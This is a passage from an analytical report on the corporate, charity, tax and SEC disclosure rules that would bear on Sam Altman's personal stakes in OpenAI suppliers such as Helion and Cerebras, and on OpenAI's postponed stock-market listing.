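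The 2024 deals with Reddit and Helion are harder to judge because OpenAI's business was then a limited liability company. Delaware lets the owners of such a company narrow or remove these duties in its operating agreement (title 6, section 18-1101). A shareholder's lawyer would have to start by reading that agreement.

### Opportunities that belong to the company

Loyalty also means not taking business opportunities that belong to the company. In the classic Delaware case, Guth v. Loft (1939), the president of a confectionery company acquired the Pepsi-Cola business for himself and built it up with his employer's money and staff. The court made him hand over the shares.

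Delaware courts now consider whether the company could afford the opportunity, whether it was in the company's line of business, whether the company had some claim to it or expectation of it, and whether taking it would put the executive in conflict with the company. Altman's first Helion shares raise little difficulty, since he bought them around the time OpenAI began as a research charity. His Cerebras shares are less clear because OpenAI once considered buying Cerebras, and it would matter whether he bought them before or after those discussions.

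Altman's purchase of more Helion shares in the round announced in January 2025 is the most awkward case. About a year later, he reportedly proposed that OpenAI buy Helion shares at more than six times that round's valuation. If the shares were a good investment for OpenAI at the later price, a shareholder could reasonably ask why he had not offered OpenAI the chance to buy at the earlier price.

Altman could point out that OpenAI's need for electricity had grown in the meantime, and that its refusal in 2026 suggests it would not have wanted the shares in 2025 either. But the choice belonged to OpenAI's directors, and it is not known whether anyone offered it to them.

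Section 122(17) lets a company give up in advance its claim to particular kinds of business opportunities. Start-ups often do this for venture capitalists who sit on their boards. Doing it for a chief executive would be less common, and no published account shows whether OpenAI has done it for Altman.

### The stricter rules for charities

A charity has no shareholders to object when its directors enrich themselves, and the law makes up for this with tougher rules. Section 5233 of the California Corporations Code, which both Musk and EyesOnOpenAI invoked, covers deals between a charity and a business in which one of its directors has a material financial interest. Unless the attorney general or a court approves the deal, the charity has to show all of the following:

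- It made the deal for its own benefit.
- The terms were fair and reasonable.
- The board approved the deal knowing the material facts, without counting the interested director's vote.
- The board had reasonably investigated and concluded that it could not get a better arrangement with reasonable effort, or no better arrangement was in fact available.

Under Delaware's section 144, the board's approval alone would be enough. Under California's rule, directors considering Helion would also have had to look into other ways of getting the power. The attorney general has up to ten years to sue over a deal that the charity never reported to him, so a time limit like the one that defeated Musk would be much less of an obstacle.

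However, section 5233 was written for charities incorporated in California, and the OpenAI Foundation is incorporated in Delaware. The business, not the Foundation, also signs the contracts with suppliers. EyesOnOpenAI would have to persuade a court to apply the section despite both facts.

Federal tax law applies wherever a charity is incorporated. Section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code penalises insiders who get more from a public charity than they give in return. The insider has to repay the excess and pay a tax of 25% of it, plus a further tax of 200% if he doesn't repay it in time. If a charity overpaid its president by $10 million, he would have to repay the $10 million and pay $2.5 million in tax, plus another $20 million if he didn't repay the money in time.

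The tax can also apply to payments by a company that the charity controls. The Foundation's power to appoint OpenAI Group's board might count as control. A supplier is treated as an insider if the charity's insiders together hold more than 35% of its votes. Altman's stake of about 31% would leave Helion just below that threshold if his votes match his shares. However, Helion shares held by other insiders, possibly including Brockman, would be added to his.

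Private foundations face a stricter rule, section 4941, which bans nearly all deals with insiders, even fair ones. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation has filed its tax returns as a public charity, so the ban has not applied to it.

### What OpenAI would have to disclose about Altman's deals

None of these laws requires OpenAI to tell the public about a conflict of interest. A listing would, because the company would have to publish an S-1, the registration document for investors. Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K (17 CFR 229.404) requires the S-1 to describe transactions with "related persons", who are the company's directors, its executive officers, anyone who owns more than 5% of its shares, and the close relatives of all these people, including Altman's husband and brothers.

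Under Item 404(a), OpenAI must disclose any deal it is party to if the amount exceeds $120,000 and a related person has a direct or indirect material interest. It must name the person, describe their interest, and give the approximate dollar value of the deal and of that interest. According to Perkins Coie's *Sunlight for Executive Pay*, the threshold was $60,000 until the SEC overhauled the rule in 2006, when it also proposed making companies disclose how they review such deals.

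Annual reports cover deals since the start of the company's last financial year. An S-1 goes back two years further, so one published in 2027 would cover deals since 1 January 2024.

An exception in the instructions to Item 404(a) would exempt many of Altman's deals from disclosure. A related person's interest does not count as material if it comes only from owning shares in the other company and all related persons together own less than 10% of that company. The table applies this rule to OpenAI's known dealings, counting only Altman's stake.

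| Dealing | Must the S-1 describe it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity agreements with Helion | Very probably | Altman owned about 31% of Helion and chaired it until March 2026 |
| Altman's proposal that OpenAI invest in Helion | No | OpenAI rejected it, and the rule covers only actual deals and those currently proposed |
| SoftBank's investment in Helion | No | OpenAI was not a party |
| Cerebras contract, loan and warrant | No | Altman owned about 0.05% |
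| Reddit content deal | No | Altman and his funds owned 7.6% |
| Stripe business deal | No | Altman's stake was about 1% at Stripe's 2024 valuation |
| Partnership with Retro | Unclear | Altman's $258 million stake was above 10% only if Retro was worth less than about $2.6 billion |
| Talks with Stoke Space | No | They produced no deal |

Investors would learn that the Helion agreements exist, roughly what they are worth, and the size of Altman's stake in Helion. If the agreements don't require OpenAI to buy anything, it might say that it cannot estimate their value. OpenAI would have to attach the contract itself only if the contract were important enough to the business, and it could usually black out commercially sensitive terms such as the price of the electricity.

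The dollar figures would also understate what Altman stood to gain. Suppose OpenAI bought $100 million of electricity from Helion, and news of the contract added $1 billion to Helion's valuation. OpenAI would report Altman's interest as roughly $31 million, his share of the contract, even though his Helion stake would have gained more than $300 million in value.

OpenAI might not have to mention Altman's stake in Cerebras. After Cerebras's first day of trading, he could have owned more than $6 billion of its shares and still held less than 10% of the company. Cerebras's table of major shareholders also omits him, so someone could read both companies' filings carefully without learning that he owned Cerebras shares.

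The 10% threshold makes some sense for finding executives who might overpay a supplier, because someone with a small stake in the supplier gets little of the overpayment. It works badly when a deal raises the other company's share price, as OpenAI's deal with Reddit did when Altman owned less than 10% of Reddit.

OpenAI would not have to list Altman's other investments. It also would not have to describe his borrowing from JPMorgan, because the SEC's rule on pledged shares covers shares in the company that is filing, and he pledged shares in start-ups. The attorneys general asked the SEC for all his interests in possible suppliers and for the proposals OpenAI had turned down, which is much more than Item 404 requires.

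OpenAI could still choose to disclose more, and after a year of press coverage its lawyers would probably advise it to. A prospectus must describe the main risks of buying the shares and include any material fact needed to keep the rest from being misleading. SEC staff can also press for additions. They publish their letters to the company, and its replies, no sooner than 20 business days after clearing the offering, so first-day investors would have to buy before seeing them.

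Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors could sue OpenAI, its directors and everyone who signed its S-1 if the filing contained a materially false or misleading statement. Altman would have to sign it as chief executive. Taylor faced no comparable risk when he told a newspaper in 2024 that Altman had followed the company's policies.

### The review policy

A company's disclosures under Item 404(b) might tell investors more than the list of deals. The company must describe how it reviews related-person transactions, including which deals its policy covers, who reviews them and by what standard, and whether the policy is in writing. It must also identify any reported deal that did not go through the review.

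Item 404(b) would require OpenAI to describe its policy publicly, though not necessarily to publish the full text. Readers could see whether the audit committee must approve a deal or only review it afterwards. They might still not learn whether Altman has to stay out of negotiations, because a company can describe its standard as vaguely as "all relevant facts and circumstances".

A related rule, Item 407(a), requires a company to name the directors it considers independent and to describe the kinds of relationship the board weighed in deciding that. OpenAI might therefore have to mention D'Angelo's interest in Cerebras even if the Cerebras contract fell outside Item 404.

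### Exchange rules and shareholders' rights

Beyond disclosure, the stock exchanges require companies to review related-party transactions. Section 314.00 of the New York Stock Exchange's manual requires the audit committee, or another independent group of directors, to review these transactions beforehand and block any that are against the interests of the company and its shareholders. Nasdaq's rule 5630 requires ongoing review by a similar group.

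Both exchanges define those transactions by reference to Item 404. A deal that need not be disclosed because Altman owns less than 10% of the other company is therefore also exempt from the compulsory review. Taylor's description of a committee that reviews every potential conflict suggests that OpenAI's own policy may be stricter. If so, a listing would add little to the review of deals such as the one with Cerebras.

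The exchanges normally require most of a company's directors to be independent, but they exempt a company if one shareholder holds more than half the votes for its board. The Foundation's power to appoint every director would probably qualify OpenAI Group for that exemption. Even with the exemption, OpenAI would need an independent audit committee. OpenAI considers most of its directors independent, so it might not use the exemption.

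A listing would also make OpenAI's directors harder to challenge in court. Under the 2025 version of section 144, courts presume that a director of a listed company has no stake in a deal to which he isn't a party if the board finds that he meets the exchange's test of independence. A shareholder needs substantial and specific facts to overcome this presumption, which doesn't apply to directors of private companies.

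People who buy shares in the listing could not sue on OpenAI's behalf over its existing contracts with Helion and Cerebras, because Section 327 of Delaware's corporation law allows such a suit only by someone who was already a shareholder when the deal took place. New shareholders would have to show that the prospectus misled them, or challenge later deals.

Section 220 lets shareholders inspect board minutes and the papers that directors received. Shareholders need a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, and some evidence to support the suspicion. OpenAI's private investors may already have that right, though start-ups often ask investors to waive it. After a listing, anyone who bought a share could request an inspection.

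### The SEC's plans to require less

The SEC is proposing to cut what listed companies must disclose. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, wants to "make IPOs great again" by making it cheaper to go public. On 19 May 2026 the agency proposed dividing most companies into large filers, which would follow the full rules, and the rest, which would follow lighter ones.

Perry, Walsh and Zepralka explain the proposed test for large filers in *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*. Under the proposal, a company would qualify only if the shares held by outsiders had been worth at least $2 billion for two years running and it had been reporting to the SEC for at least 60 months, compared with 12 months now.

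OpenAI would easily pass the size test. If only the Foundation and Microsoft count as insiders, the other shareholders' 47% would be worth almost $590 billion at November's valuation, nearly 300 times the threshold. But because of the waiting period, OpenAI would follow the lighter rules for its first five years after listing, despite being worth more than a trillion dollars. If it listed in 2027, those rules would apply until 2032.

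The important change for Altman's deals is that such companies would not have to describe their policy for reviewing related-person transactions. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal, confirms this in its summary of the package. OpenAI would still have to report deals above $120,000, so investors could read that it had signed an agreement with a company partly owned by its chief executive without learning how the board checked it.

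OpenAI would get other relief that bears on Altman's conflicts:

- It could leave risk factors out of its annual and quarterly reports, so a warning about his investments in the S-1 might not reappear.
- Its auditor would not have to vouch for its internal financial controls, which should help to catch related-party deals.
- Shareholders would get no advisory vote on executives' pay, including any large grant of shares to Altman.

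The SEC argues that the waiting period would affect few companies. It estimates that 19.2% of today's listed companies would be large filers with the waiting period and 20.7% without it. But these percentages don't reflect company size. The companies affected would be newly listed ones worth billions of dollars, and OpenAI would be among the biggest.

The package does not appear to be final. The public had until 20 July to comment, and no adoption had been reported by early December. Davis Polk's *SEC proposes to significantly reduce executive compensation disclosure for many public companies* explains that companies cannot use the new rules until the SEC adopts a final version and it takes effect, which the firm thought could happen as early as late 2026.

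On 13 November the SEC made a second proposal, about executives' pay. Companies would report pay for only their chief executive and chief financial officer, instead of the usual five or more people (SEC, 2026). OpenAI would therefore report pay for Altman and Friar but not Brockman.

Companies could also give an executive up to $150,000 a year in perks without reporting them, up from $10,000 now, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). The new limit would be more than twice Altman's 2024 salary. OpenAI would still have to report any grant of its shares to him, because the rules would still cover the chief executive's pay.

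The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), the formal text of the proposal, lists Item 404 among the rules it would amend. The changes the agency has publicised are to the pay rule, Item 402. The amendment to Item 404 may only keep the two rules consistent, since Item 404 exempts some pay that a company reports under Item 402. Nothing in the announcement suggests a higher threshold for deals like Helion's.

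SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested raising the thresholds in Item 404 or replacing them with a broader test of materiality, according to Haynes Boone's *SEC Commissioner Mark T. Uyeda Signals Possible Shifts in Executive Compensation Disclosure*. A threshold of, say, $1 million would make little difference to deals the size of Altman's. A looser materiality test might, because a $50 million contract is trivial to a company worth $1.25 trillion but could transform a start-up that its chief executive partly owns.

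The pay proposal is not final either, and the public has 60 days after its official publication to comment. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that the existing rules stay in force, and that if the SEC adopted the new ones in 2027, most companies could first use them in 2028 and would have to do so in 2029. A prospectus published next year would probably follow the existing pay rules.

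### The June filing and what the press learned

When OpenAI announced its confidential S-1 on 8 June 2026, it said it had made no final decision on timing, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). One source expected a listing as early as September, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, according to *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (Dey, 2026).

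Because the filing was confidential, it did not expose $665 billion of spending or Altman's conflicts, although a headline in the technology newspaper DigiTimes later that month said it did. The article, *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026), opens more cautiously by describing the filing as setting the stage for closer scrutiny of both.

The $665 billion is roughly what OpenAI has committed to spend on future purchases, mostly of computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look* (2026). The figure came from financial statements that The Information had reviewed. About 72% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, the cost of delivering its products, went to related parties such as Microsoft.

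Here "related parties" mainly means large investors that are also suppliers. According to audited accounts reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), OpenAI incurred $17.2 billion of expenses with Microsoft in 2025, about half of its costs. SoftBank, another big shareholder, paid OpenAI $867 million that year.

Neither article reports anything about Altman's holdings, but the figures suggest what the related-person pages of an eventual S-1 would look like. Microsoft owns far more than 5% of OpenAI, so its contracts would fill much of the space, while the Helion agreements might take up a paragraph or two. A large related-party total would therefore not be evidence of conflicts involving Altman.

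### The postponement

By late June, OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027 to go public, according to a New York Times report cited in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). The newspaper reported that SpaceX's stock-market debut was a major consideration. SpaceX had raised $85 billion, but its shares fell quickly after an early jump.

Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview with Fortune on 11 September, saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". AI agents had recently broken into websites, and a researcher had resigned from OpenAI's rival Anthropic with a public warning about both companies. Altman argued that OpenAI needed to be free to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

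Safety may well have been his main reason, but the June report suggests OpenAI had considered others. Garfinkle took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether people find it easier to talk about apocalyptic fears than present concerns. She also pointed out that investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and were still waiting for a way to sell. None of the accounts of the delay gives Altman's investments as a cause.

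OpenAI has not announced a new date and had not published an S-1 by early December. Under current SEC practice, it would have to publish the S-1 at least 15 days before it started presenting the offering to investors. Until then, it has no duty to tell the public about the Helion agreements or its review policy. Its private investors can bargain for such information, but they have no reason to share it.

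The delay also gives the SEC time to finish its May package, which may allow OpenAI to leave a description of the review policy out of its prospectus. The existing rules would have required that description if OpenAI had listed in autumn 2026.

The period that the S-1 must cover also depends on when it is published. A prospectus published in 2026 would have gone back to January 2023, two months before OpenAI chose Stripe to process its payments. One published in 2027 would go back to January 2024. If the listing is delayed until 2028, the period will start in January 2025, and OpenAI could leave out anything that had ended by then, including Altman's control of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which he gave up in April 2024. The 2024 agreement with Helion would still have to appear if it remained in force.
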